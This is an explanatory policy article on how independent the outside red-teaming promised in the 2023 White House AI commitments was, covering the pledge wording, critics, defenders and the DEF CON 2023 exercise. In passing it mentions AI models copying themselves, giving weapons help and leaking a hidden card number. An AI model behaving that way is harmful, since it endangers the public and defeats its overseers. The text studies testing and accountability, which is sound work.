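# Doubts about the independence of outside testing in the 2023 White House AI commitments

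## What the 2023 pledges said about testing

The 2023 White House AI commitments are eight voluntary promises on safety, security and public trust that leading American AI companies made to the Biden administration. President Biden announced them on 21 July 2023, with leaders of seven companies present. In the first commitment, the companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders attack new AI models to find dangerous behaviour. Critics soon asked how independent the outsiders would be, since a company could apparently choose them, limit their task and decide what the public would learn. Whether that worry was fair depends first on the wording the companies agreed to. Under that wording, they promised less than the announcement suggested, though on one point they promised more than the complaints might suggest.

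Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Tim Fist, one of the researchers who annotated the announcement for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the group included most of the developers then able to build the most capable systems (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration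 Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

The 2023 pledges have no legal force of their own. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, found no enforcement or compliance mechanism in them. It did see an indirect way to enforce them through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, which can act against deceptive business practices and has in the past treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as deception. This presumably works best where a promise is specific enough to show that a company broke it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that nobody set up a way to monitor the pledges, and that they outlived Biden's executive order on AI,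 which his successor rescinded. The companies stated only that they "intend" to keep the pledges until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

### Red-teaming, third-party testing and independence

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or do harm, to find its weaknesses. The companies used the word throughout the pledges without defining it. OpenAI described an example in an update for the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Before the company released its model GPT-4, outside red-teamers tested whether the model could help someone develop nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, whether it raised the risk of cyberattacks, what could go wrong when it used software tools, and whether it could copy itself. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, four months before the pledges, which list similar risks, so at least one signatory was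 promising something it had already done.

External red-teaming is red-teaming by people who are not the developer's employees, regardless of who chose or paid them. Third-party testing covers any assessment of a model, adversarial or not, but only by an organisation other than the developer or its customers. A chemist whom a company hires for a few days to try to get weapons advice out of a chatbot is doing external red-teaming. An institute that runs a standard set of exam questions on the same chatbot is doing third-party testing, even though the test is not adversarial. Scale AI, itself a signatory, sells a service that fits both terms. According to Wang and colleagues, it red-teams other developers' models before release.

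Neither term implies that the tester is independent. Independence here is a matter of degree and can be broken into five questions about any given test.

- Who selects the tester? A company with a free choice can avoid the people most likely to embarrass it.
- Who pays? A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody asks for it.
- Who sets the scope, meaning the risks to examine, the version of the model and the time available?
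- What access does the tester get? With black-box access a tester can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the model's internals. It also matters whether access comes before release (pre-deployment access) or after it, when the public is already using the model.
- Who controls publication? The tester may be free to write up everything, or may need the company's approval, or may have signed away the right to speak.

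Outside testers differ in how independent they are and how much they can see. When a university group uses its own money to study a model already on sale, the company doesn't control who does the testing, what they test or what they publish. But the group can test the model only after its release, with the same access as any customer. A contractor who works inside the company before launch may see far more but be unable to tell the public anything about it.

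### The numbered commitments

The White House's short document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the text that the companies agreed to in July. It opens with a preamble on the duties of AI companies, followed by the eight numbered commitments. Nearly everything on testing is in commitments 1, 4 and 6.

In commitment 1, the companies promise "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". They also promise a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for every major new model within the pledges' scope that they release to the public. The regime is to include "drawing on independent domain experts" and must give "significant attention" to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; the effects of tool use, including control of physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias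 and discrimination.

The pledges do not specify who selects the outside experts, but the wording suggests that the companies do. The sentence introducing the five areas begins "In designing the regime, they will ensure", where "they" refers to the companies. Each company therefore designs the testing of its own model, which would naturally include choosing the testers. The pledges do not mention payment. The five areas do set some requirements for scope, since a company that ignored biological weapons altogether would plainly be in breach. But they apply to the testing regime as a whole, not to the outsiders' part of it, so a company could assign four areas to its own staff and one to outsiders and still comply with the wording. The pledges also set no minimum level of access. A company could meet the commitment to draw on experts by having two people type questions into a chat window or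 by giving a team full access to the model's internals.

What the pledge requires depends heavily on the word "independent", which the text does not define. On the weakest reading, it means the expert is not an employee. A stronger reading would rule out an expert whom the company picked, paid and bound to silence. The weak reading seems more natural in context, because the companies plainly expected to recruit these people themselves, but the document does not settle which is meant. Wang and colleagues make the broader point that none of the commitments specifies what would count as satisfactory conduct, and they give the amount of internal and external red-teaming as an example.

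Commitment 1 ends with a promise that the companies will make public "their red-teaming and safety procedures" in their transparency reports, the documents that developers publish with a model and often call model cards or system cards. Because this promise covers only procedures, a company could keep it by describing how its tests were done without reporting anything the testers found.

In commitment 6, the companies commit to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. These reports "should include" the safety evaluations they conducted, significant limitations in performance, a discussion of effects such as bias, and "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Adversarial testing is roughly the same as red-teaming, so the companies promised to publish some red-teaming results as well as describe their methods.

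The fair complaint is that each company decided which results to publish and how fully. The reports cover evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". There is a decent reason for this limit, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone misuse the model. But the company judges what is responsible, and no outsider has a right to see and check what it withholds. The phrase on adversarial testing has no such qualification, so on paper it is the firmer promise, but in practice one exercise can fall into both categories. If a biologist spends a week attacking a model to see whether it gives weapons advice, the company can classify the work as a test of dangerous capabilities and apply the exception, or as adversarial testing and publish the results. The companies also didn't say how detailed the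 "results" would be. A table of success rates would qualify, and perhaps a single sentence would too. They also didn't promise to publish anything in the testers' own words.

Commitment 4 covers a different kind of outsider. The companies promise bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. An open bounty gives a company less control over who looks for flaws than hiring an expert does, since the finders can select themselves. The company still keeps a good deal of control in other ways. It decides which flaws count and pays the finders, and the text calls for "responsible disclosure", which in the security trade normally means telling the company first and giving it time to make repairs before going public. In Transformer's *AI companies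 are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman observed that the language is so vague that a bounty excluding many problems with models would arguably comply. The commitment also starts from the premise that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming", so it reads as a supplement to testing before release rather than a substitute for it.

Two other commitments concern access. In commitment 2, the companies agree to work toward sharing information on risks with one another and with governments, and to engage with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". This gives no official a right to examine a model. In commitment 3, they promise to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to limit access to "those whose job function requires it". A company could decide that an outside tester's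 job requires it, but the default is to deny outsiders deep access, and a cautious company could cite commitment 3 as a reason to offer them only black-box access. The text includes no guidance on how to reconcile protecting the weights with letting outsiders inspect the model.

The pledges omit several things one would expect in a testing regime. The companies named no tester and gave no timetable. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, the Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that no regulator or auditor was involved. The pledges also don't tie test results to release decisions. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, noted that the companies did not undertake, for example, to brief senior staff on red-team results before deciding to launch. They also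 found it unclear whether outside experts would get the version of the model about to be released or an earlier one that might still change in training. If a company retrains a model after it is tested, the results are rather weak evidence about the model people use.

### The preamble and the fact sheet

Most people who heard about the pledges in July 2023 learned of them from the President, the fact sheet, or a news story that drew on it, and did not read the numbered commitments. The administration's summaries differ from the wording of the commitments in several places.

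| | July fact sheet | July preamble | Numbered commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part played by outsiders | Testing "carried out in part by independent experts" | "external testing" | A regime "drawing on independent domain experts" |
| Timing | "before their release" | Products must be safe "before introducing them to the public" | "for all major public releases"; results of tests of "fitness for deployment" |
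| Systems covered | "their AI systems" | "their AI systems" | Only models stronger than the industry frontier |
| Publication | Reports on capabilities, limitations and appropriate use | Results of the assessments made public, without exceptions | Procedures, safety evaluations and results of adversarial testing, with an exception for dangerous capabilities |

The fact sheet is a little stronger than commitment 1 on independent experts. Under the fact sheet, experts carry out part of the testing, while under commitment 1 companies draw on experts, who might only advise the staff running the tests. The difference in timing matters more. The fact sheet puts testing before release, but the wording of commitment 1 requires only a red-teaming regime "for" releases. Commitment 6 partly fills this gap, because there is little point in evaluating a model's fitness for deployment after it has been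 deployed. A company that did all its external testing a month after launch would therefore contradict the fact sheet and be hard to defend under commitment 6, though it could make a case under commitment 1.

The widest gap is over publication, where the preamble is looser than the fact sheet. The fact sheet has nothing on test results, while the preamble has companies making "the results of those assessments public". Biden used almost the same words in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A listener could reasonably have believed that the companies would publish the test results without restriction.

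It seems right to hold the companies to the numbered commitments and to treat the rest as the administration's interpretation. The preamble describes what companies "have a duty" to do, and the list of what they are committing to begins only after it. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, published on the company's own site, includes the numbered list and the scope clause but not the preamble, though it links to the fact sheet. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which the eight September companies agreed to, has no preamble. The administration's interpretation still shaped what the public thought it had been promised. The administration did not present the pledges as sufficient. The preamble called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and Biden told the audience that managing the risks of AI would take new laws, regulations and oversight.

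### Which models the pledges covered

The commitments to red-team, offer bounties and publish reports apply only to models "within scope", and the definition of scope changed between July and September. In July, it covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The frontier meant the most capable models anyone had released, and the text lists GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples. In September, a signatory's new model was in scope if it was stronger overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company".

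To compare the July and September wordings, suppose every model could be placed on a single scale of overall power. (The text offers no such scale, which is itself a problem.) The best model anyone has released scores 100. An invented company, Fenwick, has a best model that scores 60 and is about to release one that scores 75. The July wording doesn't cover the new model, because 75 is less than 100, so Fenwick has promised no red-teaming, bounty or report for it. A company whose models were always less powerful than the best one released could therefore sign the July text without ever committing to test them. The September wording does cover Fenwick's new model, because it is more powerful than the company's previous best.

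The wording probably changed because the July version would have committed several of the September signatories to almost nothing. Companies such as Adobe and Salesforce were not competing to build the world's most powerful general model.

The September clause can also be narrower, though. It compares a new model with the best that the company has "produced", while the July examples concern models already "released". Suppose Fenwick has built a model at 120, keeps it for internal use, and puts a cheaper one at 110 on sale. The July wording covers the cheaper model, since it beats everything on the market. The September wording, read literally, excludes it, since Fenwick has already produced something stronger. Probably no one intended this. Under either wording, the internal model is also exempt from the testing regime and the reports, because both apply only to public releases.

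The word "overall" also excludes models that are mediocre in general but unusually good at one dangerous task, such as designing toxic molecules. Fist pointed out in the notes CNAS published that the July pledges would not cover such specialised systems, or any general model only as capable as GPT-4. For image models, the comparison seems to have been with other image generators. OpenAI treated DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, as within the scope of its pledges, and red-teamed it for visual information that might help someone make or spread weapons of mass destruction.

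The September document also adds some qualifications. The five risk areas now deserve attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That is sensible for a company that makes a photo editor, for example, but it also leaves one more judgement to each company. The sentence on the importance of red-teaming now includes the phrase "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The phrase doesn't clearly limit anything, because it is part of a statement of what the companies understand. But a confidentiality agreement is a contractual obligation, so a company could cite the phrase to justify a tester's silence.

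### A worked example

Suppose Fenwick now releases a model at 130, stronger than any that it or anyone else has made, so both texts cover it. For one week before the launch, Fenwick hires two virologists to find out whether the model would help someone grow or modify a dangerous virus. They sign a confidentiality agreement and work through the ordinary chat interface. Fenwick then publishes a paragraph in its transparency report, stating that outside biosecurity experts tested the model before release and that the company concluded it did not significantly increase the risk. Fenwick is in control on all five questions of independence. Has it kept its pledges?

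Two people who are not employees attacked the model, which meets the bare promise of external red-teaming in commitment 1. They did so before release, which also satisfies the fact sheet. Both are undisputed domain experts. Whether they are "independent" depends on how one reads the word, and Fenwick would say that they have no stake in the company beyond a week's fee.

Whether Fenwick kept its promise of a "multi-faceted" and "detailed" testing regime is harder to judge. One week of outside testing on one risk is neither, but outsiders need only be part of the regime, so the answer depends on what Fenwick's own staff did. If they tested the model thoroughly for cyber capabilities, tool use, self-copying and bias, the regime as a whole arguably qualifies. If nobody tested for those things, Fenwick failed to give them significant attention and breached the commitment, or came as close to breaching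 it as such loose wording allows.

Fenwick's paragraph is a thin disclosure of "procedures" under commitment 1. Wang and colleagues turned the pledges into criteria they could score, and required a structured exercise devoted to external red-teaming and a description of the outside team's role and activities. Fenwick's paragraph would probably fall short of that, though three more sentences on who the experts were, how long they had and what they tried might be enough. However, the researchers set this criterion themselves, and Fenwick could answer that it never agreed to it.

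It is even more doubtful that the paragraph discloses "results" under commitment 6. If Fenwick had written only that a test took place, it would have reported no result and failed to meet the commitment on a plain reading. It did give a conclusion, and although this is the company's own, with no figures and nothing from the virologists, the commitment requires neither. If anyone asks for more, Fenwick can reply that disclosing details about viruses would be irresponsible, which may well be true. The commitment separately requires the report to cover limitations, appropriate uses and effects such as bias, and the paragraph covers none of these.

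The week does not count towards commitment 4, because hiring two contractors for a fixed task is not a bounty, contest or prize. Fenwick also needs a programme of that kind. Commitment 2 does not require it to send the virologists' findings to any government.

In a variation on this case, the virologists find that the model does give serious help and tell Fenwick so, but Fenwick disagrees, releases the model anyway and publishes the same paragraph. The release breaks no pledge, because none of the eight makes release depend on a test. But the paragraph leaves out the most important result of the adversarial testing, which is hard to square with commitment 6 unless the exception for dangerous capabilities covers the experts' conclusion as well as the details behind it. A critic would say that the exception does not go that far, and Fenwick would say that it published its honest assessment.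 The virologists could not join the argument without breaking their agreement. The FTC could in principle treat the paragraph as deceptive, but it would first have to find out what the virologists had said.

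## What critics and defenders said

On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller reported that the pledges "don't detail who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable". Much of the commentary over the following months conflated these two complaints. The first is about the independence of the auditors, while the second is about legal force and is part of the broader complaint that the pledges were voluntary and vague.

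The complaint that the commitments lacked legal force is separate from the doubt about independence. If Congress had enacted the numbered commitments word for word, the first complaint would have been largely answered, but companies could still have complied by using testers they picked, paid and bound to silence. If the companies had instead volunteered to hand every new model to a publicly funded laboratory that could publish whatever it found, they could have pulled out at any time, but it would have been hard to say that they controlled the tester.

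### Complaints about legal force

Most of the critics quoted in the press in July 2023 complained that the commitments lacked legal force. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that many technology companies had failed to "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, a CNN story (Diamond, 2023), also quoted him as saying that such companies put profit so far ahead of other things that they will not hold themselves accountable. Steyer did not say that companies shouldn't pick their own examiners, though one could infer it from his statement.

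Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the pledges unenforceable and "relatively vague" in the Computerworld article *White House promises AI regulation called vague disappointing*. Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, said in the group's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that voluntary commitments are not enough for large technology companies and asked for enforceable rules. Neither Litan nor Fitzgerald mentioned the choice of testers.

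Common Dreams (2023), a progressive news site, collected friendlier reactions from advocates and academics. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on existential risk, welcomed a "modest, but necessary" step. Rob Reich of Stanford called the pledges a big step forward. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, described red-teaming as one of the essentials of AI safety and also asked for enforceable requirements. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised Biden on technology, liked the process more than the content. None of them mentioned the independence of testers.

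The CNAS researchers mostly belong with this group. Paul Scharre wanted the pledges to lead to binding regulation, and Michael Depp regretted that the administration had relied so heavily on nonbinding statements. Caleb Withers welcomed the pledges' third-party testing because there was no straightforward way to find all of a system's dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to have more people look, whoever selects them. Fist came closest to questioning the testers' independence. He wanted ways for companies to prove that they had met particular commitments, and warned that doing something on paper is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk. But he was concerned with proof of compliance, which a company could in principle supply using testers it had hired.

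In Congress, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal also called for new laws, as quoted in Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023). Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) said there seemed to be no standard for judging whether a company had kept its word, and that the White House could give no timeline for self-reporting or external checks. The reporters also thought companies could use the pledges to argue for delaying stricter bills.

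Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew (*The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*, 2023) that the pledges had "no teeth". She thought their vagueness might reflect what the companies had been willing to accept, and that government should regulate instead of compromising. She also objected to the list of risks, seeing the attention to models that copy themselves as part of the industry's hype. She suspected that Nvidia and IBM were absent because they did not play "that game" as much, though both signed in September. Her objection to the list bears on independence because testers whom a company assigns to look for self-copying are not checking for other risks, such as discrimination.

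Few people asked about the testers, perhaps because the fact sheet had already called them "independent experts" and anyone reacting within hours had little reason to doubt it. Accountable Tech, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, seems to have accepted that description. In its *Statement on Big Tech Companies' Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), issued on the day of the announcement, the group's director applauded the administration and listed "independent security testing" first among the useful steps.

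### Doubts about the testers

Accountable Tech took a much harder line in August, when it published the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) with EPIC and the AI Now Institute. The framework rejects any scheme that leaves key parts of the process to industry. The three groups distrusted both internal audits and "second-party" audits, which are done by vendors under contract to the company. They thought both kinds strengthen the leading companies and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They asked instead for yearly assessments after release, with audits by third parties who have full access to a system's data and programming interface. In July, EPIC had complained only about the lack of legal force, so this document is the better evidence that it also doubted contracted testers.

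The three groups offered drug regulation as a model. The comparison is useful because drug companies run and pay for their own trials but don't control the standard of proof. The regulator approves the early tests, sees the protocols for human trials in advance, reviews all the evidence and decides whether the drug goes on sale. If that arrangement is acceptable for medicines, a test can be worth something even when the company is involved, as long as someone outside the company sets the standard and sees the unfavourable results. The 2023 pledges did not give anyone that role.

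Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, stated the doubt about independence most plainly. In *The White House AI Guidelines*, which the group published six days after the announcement, Justin Kloczko complained that the agreement did not say who would do the testing or what the testing required. That is a slight overstatement, given the wording of commitment 1, but no company had to explain how it chose its experts, which was presumably his point. Kloczko also asked whom the companies would answer to when they reported risks. Most of his article, however, is about the pledges being voluntary, and he proposed an executive order as the remedy.

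Brandie Nonnecke, the founding director of a technology policy lab at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". This was a fair description, since the companies had also helped write the pledges. According to Diamond, they and the White House worked out the text over months of discussion that began in May 2023, though officials also sought advice from experts outside the industry.

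Several researchers made related points in *Leading Tech Companies Sign White House Pledge to Develop Responsible AI Testing* (2023), a collection of short comments from Northeastern University. Tomo Lazovich worried that the participating companies would decide what "safe" means for their models, and that a focus on distant catastrophe could hide present harms such as poor performance for marginalised groups. David Lazer wanted people outside industry to be able to audit what companies were doing. Ricardo Baeza-Yates worried instead that nobody knew how to do the external testing. If he was right, even independent testers who were free to publish might have produced few useful results.

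In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023), David Morar and Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, raised both complaints. They credited the companies with reasonably detailed statements of intent, but found no timelines and no accountability mechanism. They also noted that the companies would consult civil society only at their own discretion, which could leave outside groups reacting to reports after publication. They recommended independent auditing, interim reporting and agreed consequences for failure. The auditors would check whether a company had kept its pledges. Such an auditor could confirm that Fenwick, the invented company from the previous section, had hired two virologists for a week, and still have no view on whether Fenwick's model was dangerous.

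Senator Richard Blumenthal and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, both wanted a law to require testing and a change in who does it. At a Senate hearing on 25 July, Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He then proposed testing and auditing by "objective third parties" or, preferably, by a new government body. Russell, who testified that day, supported required third-party testing and asked Congress to go beyond the voluntary steps, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

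### How loose red-teaming lets companies certify themselves

Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli gave the fullest version of the doubt in *Red Teaming AI* (February 2024). By then, attention had moved to Biden's executive order on AI, which relied heavily on red-teaming. They welcomed the method but argued that it could become a rubber stamp for the industry's products. All three are AI researchers, and Sina Fazelpour was then a visiting fellow at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for writing red-teaming guidelines under the order.

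Fazelpour and colleagues started by distinguishing red-teaming from ordinary evaluation, which measures a system against expectations written down beforehand. A red team looks for flaws, including ones nobody expected, and has to be free to improvise. That freedom is useful, but it means people have to make many choices about how to run the exercise, and those choices can affect the outcome. The researchers examined three of these choices.

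- **Who sets the targets?** A system can look free of discrimination because nobody asked the team to search for discrimination. If the instructions are too narrow, on the other hand, the team finds only the problems that someone had already thought of.
- **Who is on the team, and why?** The researchers took the example of a chatbot for healthcare. Engineers from a competitor might find different weaknesses from those an academic lab would find, and advocates for underserved patients would probably look for other things again. Readers of the results therefore need to know how the team was put together, and what its members' incentives, expertise and resources were.
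- **Who defines success?** Everyone would agree that a chatbot has failed if it reveals a person's social security number. It is much harder to say whether a recipe for a bioweapon would work, how toxic a reply is, or how long a team must try before the attack counts as a failure.

A company that controls all three choices can arrange a test that its model is likely to pass, then truthfully report that the model passed. The researchers wrote that vague evaluations let companies "self-certify their products". They added that the vagueness gives companies control over the means of holding them accountable, because an outsider who doesn't know how a company made its choices cannot tell a demanding test from an easy one.

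For example, suppose Fenwick asks the virologists to spend their week testing whether the model will supply a complete, working method for growing a dangerous virus. They get eight of the ten steps, some of them unreliable, before time runs out. By Fenwick's definition the attack failed, and the company can announce that outside experts did not obtain a dangerous method. The same answers might have counted as a serious finding if Fenwick had asked how much further a novice gets with the model than without it, or if a biosecurity group had set the threshold. Another month of testing might also have led to a serious finding. All of this could happen without anyone lying, and the virologists may have complete integrity.

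A partial result of this kind is realistic. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told the Senate about a six-month study of biological misuse that his company, Anthropic, carried out with biosecurity experts. It found that the AI systems of the time could fill in some of the harder steps towards causing harm, but "incompletely and unreliably". Anthropic treated this as an early warning and added safeguards, but another company could have recorded the same finding as a pass.

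Fazelpour and colleagues were writing about what loose definitions permit, and they gave no example of a company that had rigged a test. Companies also have a reason to do some honest testing. They acknowledged in the pledges that red-teaming helps them build products that work, and an easy test is of little use to a company that wants to fix its model. The incentive to make the model look good is stronger when the company decides what to tell the public, so the argument seems to cast more doubt on published verdicts than on what a company learns privately.

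A large public exercise in Las Vegas had already shown that tighter definitions alone would not solve the problem. Researchers from the institute Data & Society attended the DEF CON security conference in August 2023, where more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models. Seven of the models came from companies that had signed the 2023 pledges or would sign them in September. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) reported in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that participants worked in 50-minute slots on 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. The credit card challenge drew more than 2,000 submissions, of which more than a thousand succeeded. Across all challenges, judges accepted about half of the submissions as real failures.

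Anyone at the conference who was willing to queue could take part in the exercise, so no company hand-picked the testers. The challenges were also clear enough for judges to score. But the organisers had fixed them in advance, so the exercise could not reveal problems that nobody had anticipated, and some participants thought it was not really red-teaming. Friedler and colleagues concluded that external teams need full and transparent access to a system, and that their findings should be disclosed. They also warned against using red-teaming as a "seal of approval", because it can assess a system only on the tests actually run.

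Brian Chen and Ranjit Singh, who worked on the Data & Society brief, made a broader objection in Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety*. Chen said that red-teaming had displaced other ways of holding AI companies to account, such as assessments of a system's social impact. Singh thought it had come to dominate partly because companies find it easy to focus on. Both would presumably have objected even to a perfectly independent red team. The academic paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) was closer to the view of Fazelpour and his co-writers, calling red-teaming, as the executive order describes it, "strikingly vague". It cited the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had itself complained that the term lacked a clear definition.

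Fazelpour and colleagues asked for openness about how and why each of the three choices was made, democratic input into at least some of them, and an independent body to oversee the process. Their proposal would still allow testers with ties to the company, but it would let outsiders see how much the company had decided. Fenwick, for example, would publish the question it gave the virologists, its reasons for choosing them, and its threshold for a pass, which was eight steps out of ten.

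### What the defenders answered

White House officials never claimed that the pledges were enforceable. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, defended them to Diamond as a "bridge to regulation" that would help government and industry learn how to make AI safe while Congress worked on laws. This defense directly answers the complaint about legal force, but it depends on Congress passing those laws. Ee and O'Brien thought it was unclear whether the commitments would help or block regulation.

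Reed also partly answered the doubts about independence by saying that external red-teaming would "help pave the way" for government oversight. Diamond took this to mean that a regulator or licensing body might eventually do the testing. Companies do not choose their regulators, so this would resolve the concern about who selects the testers. But Reed was expressing a hope about a later stage, and he effectively conceded that companies would choose the testers until then.

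Diamond's report also includes the strongest factual point in favour of the pledges. Most of the companies already ran their own red-team exercises, but all seven had now committed for the first time to let outside experts test their systems before release. This was a real change for a company that had used only its own staff. Even outsiders hired by the company may notice things that employees miss. The commitment was less new for companies that already used outsiders, and the point leaves open whom a company would let in and on what terms. It is a good answer to people who expected no outside testing at all, but Kloczko and Nonnecke had raised a different question.

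Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation defended the voluntary approach in ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023), arguing that governments and companies can create and refine "soft law" much faster than legislation. Speed is a good reason to begin with voluntary commitments, but commitments written quickly can still name an independent tester. The September revision could have named one and instead left the choice of testers to the companies.

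Some lawyers thought the pledges already had legal force because the FTC can act against companies that break their promises. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary, singled out the promise of internal and external testing as one that the FTC could act on immediately. In response to the complaint that the pledges were vague, it noted that the FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer, rather than reading it as a contracts lawyer would. This standard might also help with independence, because an ordinary person probably does not take "independent" experts to mean people whom the company picked, paid and silenced. However, the FTC would have to find that the company had misled people, so a company that openly described its testers as contractors under a confidentiality agreement would face little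 risk of enforcement.

Six days later, Nonnecke (2023), who had been sceptical in Tech Brew, published the most developed defence, *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*. She thought the pledges might be the strongest steps possible in a country where party politics often blocks legislation. On consumer protection, one of her three reasons, she argued that testing and reporting would produce documents that the FTC could use as evidence. That helps with enforcement, but a company that controls its tests also has considerable control over what the documents contain.

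Her second reason does bear on independence. She wrote that the companies had committed to invest in tools and programming interfaces that would give auditors and researchers access to data and models. With that access, outsiders could have designed and run their own tests, and the company's choice of red team would have mattered much less. But the numbered commitments do not appear to include this promise. The only tools and interfaces in them are for checking whether a company's system generated a given image or recording. The bounties in commitment 4 come with no promise of special access either.

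Nonnecke also argued that voluntary access might work better than compulsion. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a court struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about political advertisements, because the law compelled speech. She thought a law forcing AI companies to open their data and models could also be struck down, or at least spend years in court. Her warning is reasonable for compulsory publication, but the case does not obviously apply to a rule requiring a company to let a government laboratory test a model in confidence.

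Her third reason was that the pledges encourage companies to share information about risks they have in common, regardless of who does the testing. She also acknowledged that the companies have "significant financial incentives" to produce evaluations that present their systems favourably. Critics who doubted the testing's independence made a similar point, but she argued that the pledges were still worth having.

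The GovAI commentary by Ee and O'Brien, which gives their own views and not the organisation's, contains more open questions than defence. They did think the pledges were significant, and they were encouraged that five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which aimed among other things to "enable independent, standardized evaluations". Standard tests would make it harder for a company to set itself an easy one. But the forum belonged to the industry, so the companies would still have had a large say in the standard, and Amazon, Meta and Inflection had not joined.

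There was also a security case for withholding some results. For this reason, Amodei described Anthropic's biological findings to the Senate "at a very coarse level of detail", offered senators a private briefing, and said the company had already briefed government officials and private research institutes. Depp raised a related danger in the notes CNAS published. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but people who have downloaded an open model must each fix their own copy, so a careless report may tell attackers where to look.

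Neither danger means that the company alone must decide what to withhold. A cleared official or an outside expert could read the full results and confirm that the published summary was accurate. Amodei's private briefings show that this kind of disclosure is practical. By his account, though, Anthropic offered the briefings itself, and a company with embarrassing results could choose not to offer them.

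In the same testimony, Amodei largely agreed with the critics about who should test models. He thought it natural for third parties and government to lead red-teaming on national security, and said that legislation could require all models to pass set tests before release. He suggested NIST as the overseer, and wanted public funding for measurement research that was not "tied to a corporation". He also warned that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. Independence cannot solve that problem, because a government laboratory with poor tests could approve a dangerous model in good faith.

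The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for views on AI accountability. According to its *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, through NIST or researcher access, while OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on matters such as pre-deployment testing. NTIA wanted both internal and independent evaluations, and said independent ones might be necessary for the riskiest systems. It accepted that companies might arrange these voluntarily, but thought legal requirements might also be needed to hold companies accountable for their choices.

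## What scorecards of the companies' public disclosures found

Since 2023, journalists and researchers have tried to check whether the companies kept the pledges, mostly by reading what the companies published or by asking them directly. They found that the largest developers usually documented some outside testing, but fewer companies published the results. They learned less about the testers' independence because they mostly did not ask who chose the testers, who paid them or what they were free to publish. A company could therefore do well on these scorecards even if it completely controlled its testers.

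### The first-anniversary reviews

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found that companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking, but she found less evidence of progress on public reporting, information sharing and bounties. Merve Hickok, one of the outside experts who commented, wanted researchers to have broader access.

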